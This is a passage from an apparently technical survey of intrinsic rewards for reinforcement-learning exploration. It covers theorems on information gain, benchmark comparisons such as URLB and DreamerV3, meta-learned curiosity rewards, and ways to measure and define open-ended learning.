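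Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, described by four bits. One option reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three bits one at a time and never reveals the fourth. The *absolute* reward adds up the sizes of the changes in the worlds' probabilities. If the agent learns all four bits at once, the true world's probability rises by 15/16 and the other fifteen fall by 1/16 each, so the total is 1.875. If it learns a single bit, the probabilities of half the remaining worlds drop to zero and those of the other half double, which always gives a total of 1. Learning three bits one at a time therefore earns 3, more than learning all four at once.

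| Reward for a change in beliefs | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change | 1.88 | 3 |
| Squared change in square roots (Hellinger) | 1.5 | 1.76 |

The first two rewards don't have this flaw because, on average, each equals the change in one overall score of the agent's beliefs. The intermediate values cancel when the agent adds up the steps, as they do in METRA's distance reward. The totals for the other two rewards increase with the length of the path. The figures are undiscounted, but in the two lower rows the stages still have a higher total reward with any discount factor of at least 0.9.

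Maximising compression progress also doesn't guarantee that an agent learns about the world. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with two buttons, one of which reveals an unknown fact about the world as a 0 or a 1, while the other gives a random 0 or 1. The machine then repeats the first result forever. A compressor that doesn't know which button is which can't distinguish the two kinds of record, so for one of the two possible wirings, at least one policy that maximises total compression progress presses the random button. The outcome for a compressor that has a description of the possible worlds is still unknown.

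### When information gain is enough

The paper's main positive theorem concerns undiscounted information gain, summed over the agent's whole life. If the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent initially gives each a positive probability, every strict improvement in exploration increases the total. A policy that maximises the total therefore cannot be strictly worse at exploring than another available policy. If some policy can reproduce the experience of all the others, the maximisers are exactly the policies that can do so. The same holds for the squared-change reward and for any other continuous, strictly convex score of beliefs.

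The theorem needs a finite number of worlds to connect the average error with the worst case. If the least likely world has probability $a$, an average error of $\varepsilon$ means an error of at most $\varepsilon/a$ in any one world. With 100 equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.1 in any one. With infinitely many worlds, the probabilities can get arbitrarily small, so this bound no longer limits the worst-case error.

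This happens with the alarm, where the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. An agent that inspects gains 1 bit at once and, on average, the other by waiting to see when the alarm rings. An agent that plays gains the same 2 bits gradually from the silence or the alarm, so the undiscounted totals are equal and inspecting earns no extra reward. With any discount or finite time limit, inspecting earns more.

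Discounting isn't a general remedy, though. Suppose one option reveals a single bit now, and another reveals that bit and two others, all after two more steps. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first earns 1 and the second earns $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$, so the agent takes the option from which it learns less.

Viteri and colleagues extend the guarantee to some infinite collections of worlds, provided that the starting uncertainty is finite, every world has a positive probability, and every sequence of worlds contains a subsequence that approaches a world in the collection. The alarm worlds fail the last condition because, as the delay grows, they approach a world outside the collection, in which inspection indicates that an alarm will come but it never does.

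### A score for every collection of worlds

They also construct a score that works for any collection of worlds, provided the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations. It lists experiments that the agent could have carried out, measures how badly the agent's history reproduces each, and subtracts a weighted sum of these errors from 1:

$$J(\pi) = 1 - \sum_{j} w_j\, \ell_j(\pi).$$

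Here $\ell_j(\pi)$ is the error that remains on experiment $j$ no matter how long the agent collects data, and the weights $w_j$ are positive and add up to 1. The infinite list of experiments includes a close approximation to every finite experiment. Any strict improvement in exploration therefore lowers at least one error without raising any other, which increases the score.

Someone still has to choose the weights in the score, much as someone has to choose a behaviour descriptor in novelty search. Suppose an agent can read only one of two unknown bits. If it reads the first with probability $s$, its errors are $(1-s)/2$ for the first bit and $s/2$ for the second. Changing $s$ lowers one error only by raising the other, so the weights determine which bit matters more.

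No algorithm can calculate such a score for every policy, either. An agent might wait while it runs a computer program and reveal an unknown bit only if the program stops. Its score would depend on whether the program ever stops, so an algorithm that could always calculate the score would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. This doesn't rule out calculating the score for a limited set of policies, or finding a good policy without scoring all of them.

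### Planning in 22 classes of worlds

A small-scale test of the idea used 22 collections of four or eight possible worlds. Some collections had noisy sensors, delayed readings or irreversible choices, and 15 were randomly generated. The planner knew the rules of every possible world but not which one the agent was in. It computed three-step policies to maximise information gain, the squared-change reward or a count bonus, or to minimise simulation error directly. Simulation error was either the mean or the largest error over all 128 deterministic three-step experiments.

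The researchers then searched 32,768 four-step experiments for the one that was hardest to reproduce. Minimising the mean error did better than maximising the squared-change reward in 18 collections, worse in two and equally well in two. But an alternative policy minimised the largest error while keeping at least as much squared-change reward as the mean-error policy. It did better than the mean-error policy in 15 collections and worse in six.

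In another test, the planner chose new policies with four or five steps. The reference experiments were six three-step policies, one from each method. The table shows in how many of the 22 collections each kind of policy could reproduce these six experiments with an error of at most 0.02.

| What the policy optimised | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 5 | 8 |
| Squared change in beliefs | 6 | 10 |
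| Count bonus | 3 | 5 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 1 | 4 |
| Mean simulation error | 4 | 14 |
| Largest simulation error | 4 | 16 |

Direct simulation scores led clearly at five steps but not at four. With a stricter limit of 0.01 at five steps, mean simulation error and squared change tied at nine collections each. The researchers also designed these comparisons after looking at the cases. In an earlier test on ten collections, with criteria set in advance, a simulation score tied with the squared-change reward on five and lost to it on five. The study therefore gives little reason to replace information gain or squared change in practice, especially since its planner had exact knowledge that a learning agent lacks.

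### From exact optima to learning agents

The theorems concern policies that maximise a reward exactly. A learning agent tries many other policies first, and Viteri and colleagues point out that its training history may already contain the evidence its final policy doesn't collect. If the agent could restart the alarm machine many times with the same delay, it would probably inspect the machine at least once by chance.

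The rewards are also simplified. The count bonus uses exact counts of four signals instead of a learned model of images, the prediction errors come from ideal forecasts, and the DIAYN result doesn't cover a trained classifier. The mathematical results have proofs in Lean, but AI systems wrote them, and the researchers note that proving a formula correct doesn't show that it matches the published method. The paper appeared only in October 2026, so it hasn't been independently checked yet.

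The counterexamples refute the general claim that maximising one of these rewards produces the best exploration, but they don't show how often the problem arises. In an ordinary maze, a new room is usually both novel and informative, so a count bonus and information gain may well lead the agent to the same room. In an environment that does resemble the alarm machine, however, a better optimiser would only make the agent choose the display more reliably.

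Novelty looks better in simulations of learning agents. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compares six intrinsic rewards in agents that build their own models of randomly generated worlds. Information gain was usually best for finding every state and learning an accurate model, and novelty was usually best for visiting states evenly. Combining the two came close to the best result on all three measures.

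## Comparing intrinsic objectives and searching for better ones

Gruaz and colleagues could measure directly what their agents had learned, because they had generated the worlds and knew every rule. For simulated robots and video games, researchers more often use an indirect test. They let an agent explore without a task reward, then give it a task they had withheld. In a *zero-shot* test, the agent attempts the task without practising it. In a *few-shot* test, it practises for a short, fixed time, and the researchers compare it with an agent that had the same practice but never explored.

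### The Unsupervised RL Benchmark

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, turned the few-shot test into a standard procedure. Until then, researchers had tested their objectives on different tasks and with different learning algorithms, so a higher score didn't necessarily mean a better objective. The Unsupervised RL Benchmark has three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robotic arm. Each body has four tasks, such as standing, walking, running and flipping for the walker, or reaching for one of four positions for the arm. The test has three steps:

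1. Train the agent for up to 2 million steps on an intrinsic reward alone, saving copies along the way.
2. Train a copy on each task for 100,000 steps, now with the task reward.
3. Divide its score by the score of an agent that trained on the task for 2 million steps.

Laskin and colleagues ran eight objectives through this test, changing only the intrinsic reward. The best reached 40 to 70 per cent. With exact readings of their position and joints, most agents did no better than one that had skipped the exploration. Most lost another 20 to 50 per cent when learning from camera images. Novelty objectives did best with exact readings, and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module did best with images. Control objectives did worse overall and did not come first on any task.

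The most worrying result was that longer exploration often didn't help, so the agents seemed to be wandering aimlessly. Laskin and colleagues made 18 comparisons, each for one family of objectives on one body. In nine of them, the score stayed level or fell as exploration got longer.

In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) found another explanation. The earlier agents had carried over networks that chose and valued actions to earn an intrinsic reward, which disappeared when the task began. Rajeswar and colleagues also gave their agents a world model, because a model of how a leg moves, for example, is still correct when the reward changes. With the world model, longer exploration improved the overall results for every family of objectives.

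| Agent, learning from images | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|
| No exploration, no world model | 18% |
| No exploration, world model | 28% |
| Ensemble disagreement, no world model | 39% |
| Ensemble disagreement, world model | 77% |
| The same, with a better choice of what to carry over | 83% |
| The same, with planning added | 89% |
| A different surprise objective, otherwise the same | 94% |

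The ensemble disagreement score more than doubled with the same objective, and changing the objective at the end added about five points. A low score on this benchmark may therefore result from using the agent's experience poorly rather than from a poor objective.

The best objective also depended on the body. Novelty and surprise objectives worked better for the walker and the four-legged robot, while control objectives and random actions worked better for the arm. Rajeswar and colleagues point out that a policy that has learned to move far from the start can make an arm miss its target. They therefore discarded the exploration policy before training the arm on its tasks but kept it for the other two bodies.

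### Twenty-four objectives in one agent

Keller and colleagues made a much larger comparison of nine curiosity, four entropy and eleven competency objectives. They tested all of them in the same agent, DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains its policies on sequences of events that the model generates. An objective could influence the world model only through the experience the agent collected.

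In 25 control tasks, the agent received readings from its own body and explored for 1 million steps. In Craftax, a version of the Crafter game from the OMNI experiments, it saw only images and explored for 5 million steps. The researchers expressed each score as a percentage of what the same kind of agent achieved when it trained on the task reward.

In the zero-shot tests, curiosity objectives did best as a family on both the control tasks and Craftax. Many objectives reached 100 per cent on the control tasks, but the best score in Craftax was 51 per cent. Plain prediction error did well in Craftax, while many of the entropy and competency objectives that had beaten random exploration on the control tasks gave no benefit there.

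In Craftax, unlike in the control tasks, the agent learns from images and has to plan how to make its tools. Keller and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by testing the walker with images. Curiosity objectives still came close to the score of an agent that had trained on the task, so the researchers attribute the low scores in Craftax mainly to the planning. Competency objectives did much worse with images, even on the walker.

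"Zero-shot" has a fairly weak meaning here. While the agent explored, a separate part of it learned to predict the task rewards it happened to receive and trained a task policy on those predictions. This part did not affect the exploration or the world model, and the agent never practised the task deliberately. But if the agent happened to make a pickaxe while exploring, it also learned that making one earns points.

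The few-shot test removed this advantage. The researchers kept the world model and the stored experience, reset everything the agent had learned about the task reward, and let it practise Craftax for 500,000 steps. The agent using Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty within the episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime, scored highest at 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The agent without exploration needed about 3.1 million steps, roughly six times as many, to reach 15.8.

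That saving doesn't count the 5 million steps of exploration. For a single task, exploring and then practising takes 5.5 million steps, which is more than learning the task directly. If exploration saved as many steps on a second task, exploring first would take slightly fewer steps in total, 6.0 million instead of 6.2 million. Exploration could also be worthwhile for a single task if steps with a task reward are hard to obtain, for instance because a person has to score them.

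Keller and colleagues suggest that Never Give Up did well because its memory of the current episode makes up for the world model's poor memory. This is plausible but uncertain, because the exploring policy trained on imagined sequences of only 15 steps, and the reward's memory covered no more than that.

### How secure the lead is

The curiosity family's lead depends partly on how the researchers combined the results. They ranked all 24 objectives in six settings, on a scale from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best, and averaged the four best objectives in each family. Curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competency 53. But there were only four entropy objectives, so the average included even the weakest, while for curiosity they left out the five weakest of nine.

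The results are less one-sided when averaged over nine few-shot settings. Never Give Up improved on learning from scratch by an average of 23.8 points, plain prediction error by 17.7, and Proto-RL by 25.8. Proto-RL is an entropy objective that groups the agent's experience into clusters before measuring novelty. The entropy family is therefore still worth considering for someone choosing a single objective.

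These averages also show that refinements often don't help. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which learns special features for its predictions, gained 12.8 points, less than plain prediction error. Keller and colleagues think the world model's own features were already good enough. However, adding memory of the current episode to Random Network Distillation, which turns it into Never Give Up, raised the gain from 20.1 points to 23.8.

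None of the 24 objectives prepared an agent for every task. In a simulated kitchen, no agent learned to open the hinged cabinet, and only the agent using Proto-RL succeeded at the bottom burner task, in 20 per cent of its attempts.

### What the shared agent may favour

Using the same agent throughout makes the comparison fairer, but that agent may suit some objectives better than others. The tests measure how good a world model the agent's experience produces, and a curiosity objective rewards the agent for finding whatever that model predicts badly. Competency objectives produce skills, which the tests don't measure. If a robot has learned to walk in ten directions, its task policy can't use those skills, and the robot benefits only from having more data to train its world model.

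The researchers also had to adapt many objectives. They computed empowerment only one step ahead, although a robot often needs several steps before its options differ much from one place to another. During training, each skill lasted for the 15 imagined steps, so the agent had little chance to learn from longer effects. Keller and colleagues accept that the results might change with a world model that took skills into account.

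Control objectives also lagged in the Unsupervised RL Benchmark, where the agents did keep their policies, which suggests that DreamerV3 isn't the only reason for their poor results. However, Laskin and colleagues suspected that their way of training on the tasks made poor use of skills, so neither comparison fully tests control objectives.

The scores also depend on how long the task policy trains in imagination before the agent starts practising. In Craftax, increasing this training from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the zero-shot scores but reduced how much the agents gained from practice. Keller and colleagues suggest that the policy becomes committed to the parts of the game that the model has already learned.

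### Scoring behaviour after the fact

All these comparisons require training a new agent for every objective. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) avoided this in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*. They recorded what seven agents saw in three Atari games, and what five of them saw in Minecraft, about 2.1 billion steps in all. Some agents had trained on a task reward, some on an intrinsic reward and some on both. One acted at random and one did nothing. The researchers shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, so that they could count how often each shrunken image occurred. They used the counts to calculate how each agent would have scored on three intrinsic objectives.

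They compared these scores with the task reward and with *human similarity*, which is the number of images both the agent and human players saw, divided by the number either saw. If an agent saw 60 different images, the players saw 50, and 10 of these were the same, the similarity is 10/100, or 0.1. The table shows the correlations, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation.

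| Measure | Correlation with task reward | Correlation with human similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the images seen | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Empowerment | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Task reward | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Entropy and information gain correlated more strongly with similarity to human behavior than the task reward did. Matusch and colleagues conclude that these objectives may be better than a typical task reward for building agents that behave like human players.

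The correlations probably overstate how closely the measures agree, because the agent that did nothing came last on all of them. In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest entropy and information gain, because moving the camera is enough to produce new images. An agent trained to maximise either measure might learn to do the same. The recordings show only how the measures relate when most agents are pursuing something else. Matusch and colleagues also did not know what instructions the human players had received, so some may have been trying to score points and others just looking around.

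### When the ranking changes

Gruaz and colleagues show how much a comparison of intrinsic objectives can depend on the environment. In one set of simulations, they arranged 96 states either in a line or in a branching tree. Many actions also led to a *sink*, a small group of states that is easy to enter and hard to leave. The agent that sought novelty was among the best at finding every state and learning an accurate model in the line, but among the worst in the tree.

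The novelty-seeking agent sometimes preferred an action that led to a rarely visited state over one it had never tried, so it missed whole branches of the tree. Agents that sought information gain tried every action. This helped them in the tree, but in the line it kept sending them back to the sink.

The ranking also depended on the purpose of exploring. Gruaz and colleagues hid a reward in each world and measured how quickly the agents reached it. Information gain usually worked best if the reward was there from the start, or if it appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent learned its location. Novelty usually worked best if the reward appeared later unannounced. Similarly, a delivery robot given an address needs an accurate map, but a robot looking for lost property has to keep visiting every room.

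The empowerment-seeking agent did badly at all of this. It had no model of the unexplored areas, so it estimated that it would have little control there and stayed away. When the researchers gave it a correct model, it spent most of its time in the room with the most exits.

These agents had perfect memory and explored worlds of about 100 states, so the rankings may not carry over to robots. But if simple changes to these small worlds can reverse the rankings, a ranking from one game or robot is weak evidence of the ranking in another.

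### Letting fitness choose the reward

Researchers who compare 24 objectives are searching by hand: they write down the candidates, test each one and keep the best. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes a general form of this search, modelled on evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but animals learn from hunger, pleasure and curiosity rather than from how many descendants they have. These feelings evolved because they led the animals' ancestors to behave in ways that helped them reproduce.

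Their *optimal-reward framework* accordingly separates two measures. The *fitness* $F$ is what the designer ultimately cares about, added up over the agent's whole life. The inner reward $r$ is what the agent learns from. An outer loop tries different inner rewards, lets agents live with them in a range of environments, and keeps the one that gives the highest average fitness:

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{E}\bigl[F(h_{r,E})\bigr],$$

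where $h_{r,E}$ is the life history of an agent that learns from reward $r$ in environment $E$.

Suppose fitness is the number of berries a robot collects in its life. Berries grow beside its base in some environments and on the far side of a wood in others. The outer loop tests three inner rewards:

| Inner reward | Berries beside the base | Berries beyond the wood | Average if both are equally common |
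|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting berries | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| Collecting berries and seeing new places | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Seeing new places | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The mixed reward produces the highest fitness, even though fitness counts only berries. A robot rewarded only for collecting berries never happens to cross the wood, so it never learns that berries exist. The bonus for new places makes up for the robot's limitations as a learner. A perfect planner with unlimited computing power would not need the bonus, because it could work out when exploring was worthwhile.

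Which reward wins also depends on how common each environment is. If the berries grow beside the base in nine environments out of ten, the averages become 81 for berries alone and 78 for the mixed reward, so the outer loop selects the berry reward alone. If fitness instead counted the places the robot had mapped, the reward for seeing new places would probably win.

### Searching through curiosity programs

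In the berry example, someone still had to think of the three candidates. *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (Alet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes how a computer can assemble them from parts. Each candidate is a short program with at most seven operations, which can include neural networks, stores of past experience and comparisons with the nearest earlier states. At every step, the program calculates an intrinsic reward from what has just happened, and a second program combines this with the task reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains on the combined reward, and the outer loop scores the candidate by the task reward the agent collects over its life.

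Small combinations of these parts can produce Random Network Distillation, ensemble disagreement, methods similar to novelty search, and methods that nobody has tried. A program doesn't specify whether a state is an image or a list of joint angles, so the same program can run in a maze and on a walking robot.

There were tens of thousands of programs, and testing them all in the hardest environments would have taken decades of GPU time. Alet and colleagues reduced the work in several ways:

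- They fed the same made-up data to different programs and discarded duplicates that gave the same output.
- They discarded programs whose neural networks could reach a perfect score without looking at the data.
- They tried programs in quick, easy environments first and took only the successful ones to harder environments.
- They predicted how well a program would do from the operations it contained. The predictions had a correlation of 0.54 with the actual results, which was enough to find most of the best programs after searching half of the possibilities.
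- They stopped a run early if the agent was well behind the best programs at the same stage.

The search found two new algorithms that matched or outperformed published ones designed by people. The tests included moving around a grid, landing a simulated spacecraft and controlling a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". One of the algorithms is simple and makes sense in hindsight. The other is so complicated that Alet and colleagues doubt a person would have thought of it.

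Stopping runs early discards any program whose benefits appear late in an agent's life. The outer loop can therefore make the same mistake as an agent that follows learning progress and gives up on an activity because progress is slow at first. The programs could also use the task reward, so the results don't show how well an agent would explore with the new intrinsic rewards alone.

Researchers still learn intrinsic rewards this way, as in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024). Gruaz and colleagues propose developing such methods with their 2025 world generator, which would let researchers control how varied the environments are. The 2026 self-play method SOAR has a similar pair of loops, but its outer loop improves a problem generator instead of a reward formula. SOAR also needs an outside test, which its reference set provides.

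### Where the choice goes

With an automated search, the designer still decides what is worth doing, but by choosing the fitness measure and the environments instead of the inner reward. This is an improvement when those are easier to specify. A farmer may not know how to reward a robot for useful exploration, but can easily count the berries at the end of the season and describe the fields where the robot will work. The outer loop can use a measure far too sparse for the agent to learn from, because it only has to compare whole lifetimes. The search takes a lot of compute, but a single search can supply the reward for many agents.

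The method helps much less when the aim is general ability. The agent can explore without a task reward after the search, but during the search the outer loop needs a score to maximise. If nobody can say how to measure general ability over a lifetime, the score has to be a proxy, such as the number of states visited or the success rate on twelve tasks, which brings back the problem of choosing one.

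Even with a good measure of fitness, a search can select a poor reward if it uses a poor range of environments. The simulations by Gruaz and colleagues suggest that a search in unbranched mazes could favour novelty, while a search in branching mazes could favour information gain. If none of the environments contains a source of unpredictable noise, such as a television, the search can't expose the weakness of a reward for prediction error, and the finished agent may get stuck at the first television it meets. Designers who know about that trap can put a television in some of the environments, which is probably easier than writing a reward that is immune to it. For traps they haven't thought of, they can only vary the environments widely and test the chosen reward in environments not used in the search.

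## Measuring progress during training

A search for better rewards can compare agents' whole lifetimes, but an engineer training a single agent needs to know sooner whether it is still learning. The intrinsic reward is the most convenient number to watch because the agent already computes it, but the same reading can have opposite causes. If a robot is rewarded for prediction error and its reward falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the robot may have learned to predict how its arm moves, or it may have stopped in front of a blank wall. If the reward stays at 0.8, the robot may keep making discoveries, or it may be watching static.

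Training also pushes the agent to raise its reward by any available means, so the reward can become less informative as the agent gets better at earning it. Progress therefore needs to be measured separately from the reward. In Pu and colleagues' experiments without a gate, the models' answers were almost perfectly consistent with each other, but nearly all of them were wrong.

### Counting states and behaviours

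The simplest one is coverage:

$$C(t) = \frac{\text{cells visited up to time } t}{\text{cells the agent could reach}}.$$

Coverage is good at revealing an agent that is stuck. If a robot has entered 30 of 100 zones and the number hasn't changed for a day, its objective is probably too restrictive. But coverage rises whenever the robot enters a new zone, whether or not it learns anything there, and it never falls when the robot forgets. A count of distinct behaviours has the same faults. (The QD-score adds the quality of each behaviour, but only if someone has defined quality.)

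In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) suggest counting the new goals an agent discovers or masters and extrapolating the curve. They would call learning open-ended if the count keeps growing, even logarithmically, but not if it approaches a constant. These cases are hard to tell apart in a finite run. Suppose an agent masters 50 new goals each time its total training time doubles. The count never levels off, but after a million steps the next 50 goals take another million, so the curve looks almost flat.

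A high rate of novelty can also be a bad sign. *TerraLingua* (2026) studies populations of language-model agents whose written artifacts can build on earlier ones. Two experimental conditions had high novelty rates, but their artifacts scored only 0.60 and 0.63 for complexity, about the same as in a condition with less novelty. Few of the new artifacts led to long lines of descendants, and *TerraLingua* attributes the extra novelty to noisier writing.

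### Counting solved challenges

*Enhanced POET* counts challenges that the system has created and then overcome. Its measure is the *accumulated number of novel environments created and solved*, or ANNECS. A new obstacle course adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

1. The course is neither too easy nor too hard when tested with every controller from the run so far, including archived ones.
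2. The system eventually solves it.

Repeating an old challenge adds nothing to the count, because an earlier controller would find it too easy, and neither do impossible courses. In runs of 60,000 rounds, the original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000, as the system ran out of new combinations of stumps and gaps. Enhanced POET draws its terrain with a neural network that can grow more complex, and its count was still rising almost steadily at the end. The rise slowed slightly after 30,000 rounds, which the researchers attribute to harder courses taking longer to solve.

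Enhanced POET also measures a course's novelty differently, by comparing how the controllers rank on each course rather than comparing the courses' settings. Suppose one of three walkers lifts one leg high. It comes last on flat ground, because its gait wastes energy, but first among tall stumps. The algorithm turns the ranks into numbers from 0.5 for the best to −0.5 for the worst. If the other two walkers keep their order, the results, with the high-stepping walker listed last, are (0.5, 0, −0.5) on flat ground and (0, −0.5, 0.5) among stumps, a distance of about 1.22. A course that leaves the order unchanged is at distance zero, however different it looks. With this measure, the algorithm needed 82 per cent more training steps than with the hand-made one to produce the same variety of courses, but the new measure doesn't depend on what the courses are made of.

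ANNECS also has limitations. A course stays in the count even if the agent later forgets how to cross it. The count could also rise through a long series of slightly wider gaps, each just hard enough to qualify. ANNECS doesn't apply to an agent in a single fixed world, where there are no new environments to count.

The researchers acknowledge that a sceptic might see the whole process as meandering and close to random. They reply that their walkers learned to cross jagged ground and brace for landing after a long fall. Direct training and a gradual curriculum could solve courses from early in the runs but did much worse on later ones. This comparison is better evidence of skill than the count alone, although the researchers again picked the test courses from those POET had solved.

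### Measures from artificial life

Researchers in artificial life, who build evolving populations in software, have worked on the same problem since the 1990s. Their *evolutionary activity statistics* follow *components* of a population, such as genes, and measure how long they survive. If $a_i$ is how long component $i$ has existed and $D$ is the number of components present, the average activity is

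$$\bar A = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i.$$

Some components survive by luck. To estimate the effect of luck, researchers make a *shadow run* that replaces selection with random choices, then subtract its result from that of the main run. If components survive an average of 400 generations in the main run and 30 in the shadow run, selection accounts for about 370. Researchers also track the number of components and the activity of new ones, then classify the system's activity as absent, bounded or unbounded.

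*The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) explains how this can mislead. A gene that selection preserves unchanged keeps adding to the average, so a population that has stopped evolving can look more and more active. The median helps, but it still fails if more than half of the components are merely being preserved.

One toolbox for evolving populations measures change, novelty, complexity and ecology (roughly, the diversity of coexisting organisms). A population that alternates between red and blue creatures keeps changing but soon stops producing novelty. To remove noise without a shadow run (a parallel run with random selection), researchers can count only organisms that still have descendants after a set number of generations.

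*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) argues that some of these measures make sense only in Avida, a platform for evolving computer programs. This seems too strong, since Dolson and colleagues also tested them on a simple mathematical model, and Soros adapted an earlier version to the coloured creatures of Chromaria. But the toolbox's definition of a component assumes a genome whose elements together determine fitness, so it doesn't suit every system. There is also good reason to keep the measures separate, because *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) found that novelty, complexity and adaptation were only loosely linked, so a rise in one doesn't establish a rise in the others.

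An engineer could adapt both filters to a learning agent. An agent acting at random in the same world could serve as the shadow run. This comparison would have exposed the problem with entropy in Minecraft, where the random agent scored highest. The engineer could also count only the behaviours that the agent can still repeat a million steps after first showing them.

### Percentiles across many tasks

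If an agent faces thousands of tasks, an average score can hide complete failure on many of them. Scores may not be comparable either, because one game might allow 10 points and another 500. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* therefore divides the agent's score for each goal $g$ by an estimate of the best achievable score:

$$\hat s(g) = \frac{s(g)}{s_{\text{best}}(g)}.$$

XLand's games have several players, so $s(g)$ is the agent's score with the least favourable co-players. The estimate $s_{\text{best}}(g)$ is the highest such score that any mixture of the trained agents can achieve. The researchers record every percentile of the results from the 0th (the worst) to the 50th (the median). One agent is better than another if it does at least as well at all 51 percentiles and better at one or more.

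Suppose one agent scores 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 on five goals, and another scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The first has the higher average, 0.40 against 0.26, but the second ranks higher on this measure because it is better at every percentile up to the median. The measure is designed to favour broad ability over narrow expertise. If the first agent's third score were 0.9 instead of 0, it would have a higher median but a lower minimum, so neither agent would count as better.

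*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* usually reports only the 20th percentile of the agent's scores on 1,000 held-out tasks. A value of 0.5 means that the agent scores at least 0.5 on 80 per cent of the tasks.

A percentile can fall without the agent getting worse. If the agent earns 40 points on a task where the best known score is 50, its normalized score is 0.8, but this drops to 0.5 when a new agent earns 80. Researchers therefore have to recalculate old results before comparing generations. Percentiles also don't show which tasks the agent can do, so they stay the same if it forgets ten tasks and learns ten others with the same scores.

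### Matches against earlier versions

In a competitive game, an engineer can save copies of the agent and let the current version play them. No one has to estimate the best possible score, but beating the previous copy isn't enough. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock beats its predecessor every time and makes no progress. A stricter measure is the lowest win rate against any earlier version:

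$$w(t) = \min_{t' < t} P(\text{version } t \text{ beats version } t').$$

The agent that has just returned to rock loses to its earlier paper version, so $w(t)$ is zero.

Even a high value reflects only the strategies the agent has tried, so an agent that defeats all its earlier versions can still have a weakness that none of them exploited. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which researchers searched for ways to beat strong Go programs trained by self-play and found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

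### Periodic tests on held-out tasks

Most intrinsic objectives involve no opponent, so the engineer needs held-out tasks. Sigaud and colleagues describe a 2018 proposal to draw them at random from the whole range that the environment allows, which makes it possible to compare agents that have practised quite different things. To measure progress during training, the engineer can test the agent on them at intervals:

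1. Save a copy of the agent.
2. Give the copy a zero-shot or few-shot test on each held-out task and record every result.
3. Discard the copy, so that nothing it experienced in the test reaches the original.

In the island study, repeated tests would have shown which hours were useful. The main weakness of such tests is that they detect only what the tasks require. They can also miss a partly learned skill, because a robot that has learned three of the four movements needed to open a drawer still fails.

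### Three definitions of open-endedness

These indicators show what has happened so far. Researchers who study *open-endedness* want to define a process that never stops producing something new.

Sigaud and colleagues define a process as open-ended for an observer if, at every point, it will eventually produce something else the observer finds new. Counting 1, 2, 3 and so on meets this definition if the observer treats each number as new. Sigaud and colleagues accept that a demanding observer would need a stricter idea of novelty, and that their definition doesn't require the agent to get better at anything.

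Hughes and colleagues also rely on an observer, but their observer learns. It studies a system's products up to time $t$ and predicts a later product $T$, with an error $\ell(t,T)$. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both novel and learnable. They are novel if, whatever the observer has studied so far, there is always a product further ahead that is harder to predict:

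$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

They are learnable if studying more of the history always makes a given product easier to predict:

$$\forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

The invented errors below fit both conditions, since they rise from left to right and fall from top to bottom.

| Products studied | Error on product 10 | Error on product 20 | Error on product 30 |
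|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Random static fails the novelty condition because, once the observer knows how the static is distributed, the observer's expected error is the same for every future picture. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels fails the learnability condition because earlier channels don't help the observer predict later ones.

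Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. Someone who already knew the perfect strategy for Go would find nothing new in a program learning the game, and a weak player might eventually be unable to learn from it. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA as open-ended for about a month of training, after which novelty began to plateau.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without learning anything that improves its performance. They work with *bandits*, the rows of slot machines used to study exploration, and define the *bit-equivalent* of an expected reward $\rho$ as

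$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)] \ge \rho} I(\theta; A).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the machines, $A$ is the chosen machine, and $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is its average payout. $B_\rho$ is the least information about $\theta$ that an agent needs to choose well enough to earn $\rho$. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent keeps growing in proportion to time.

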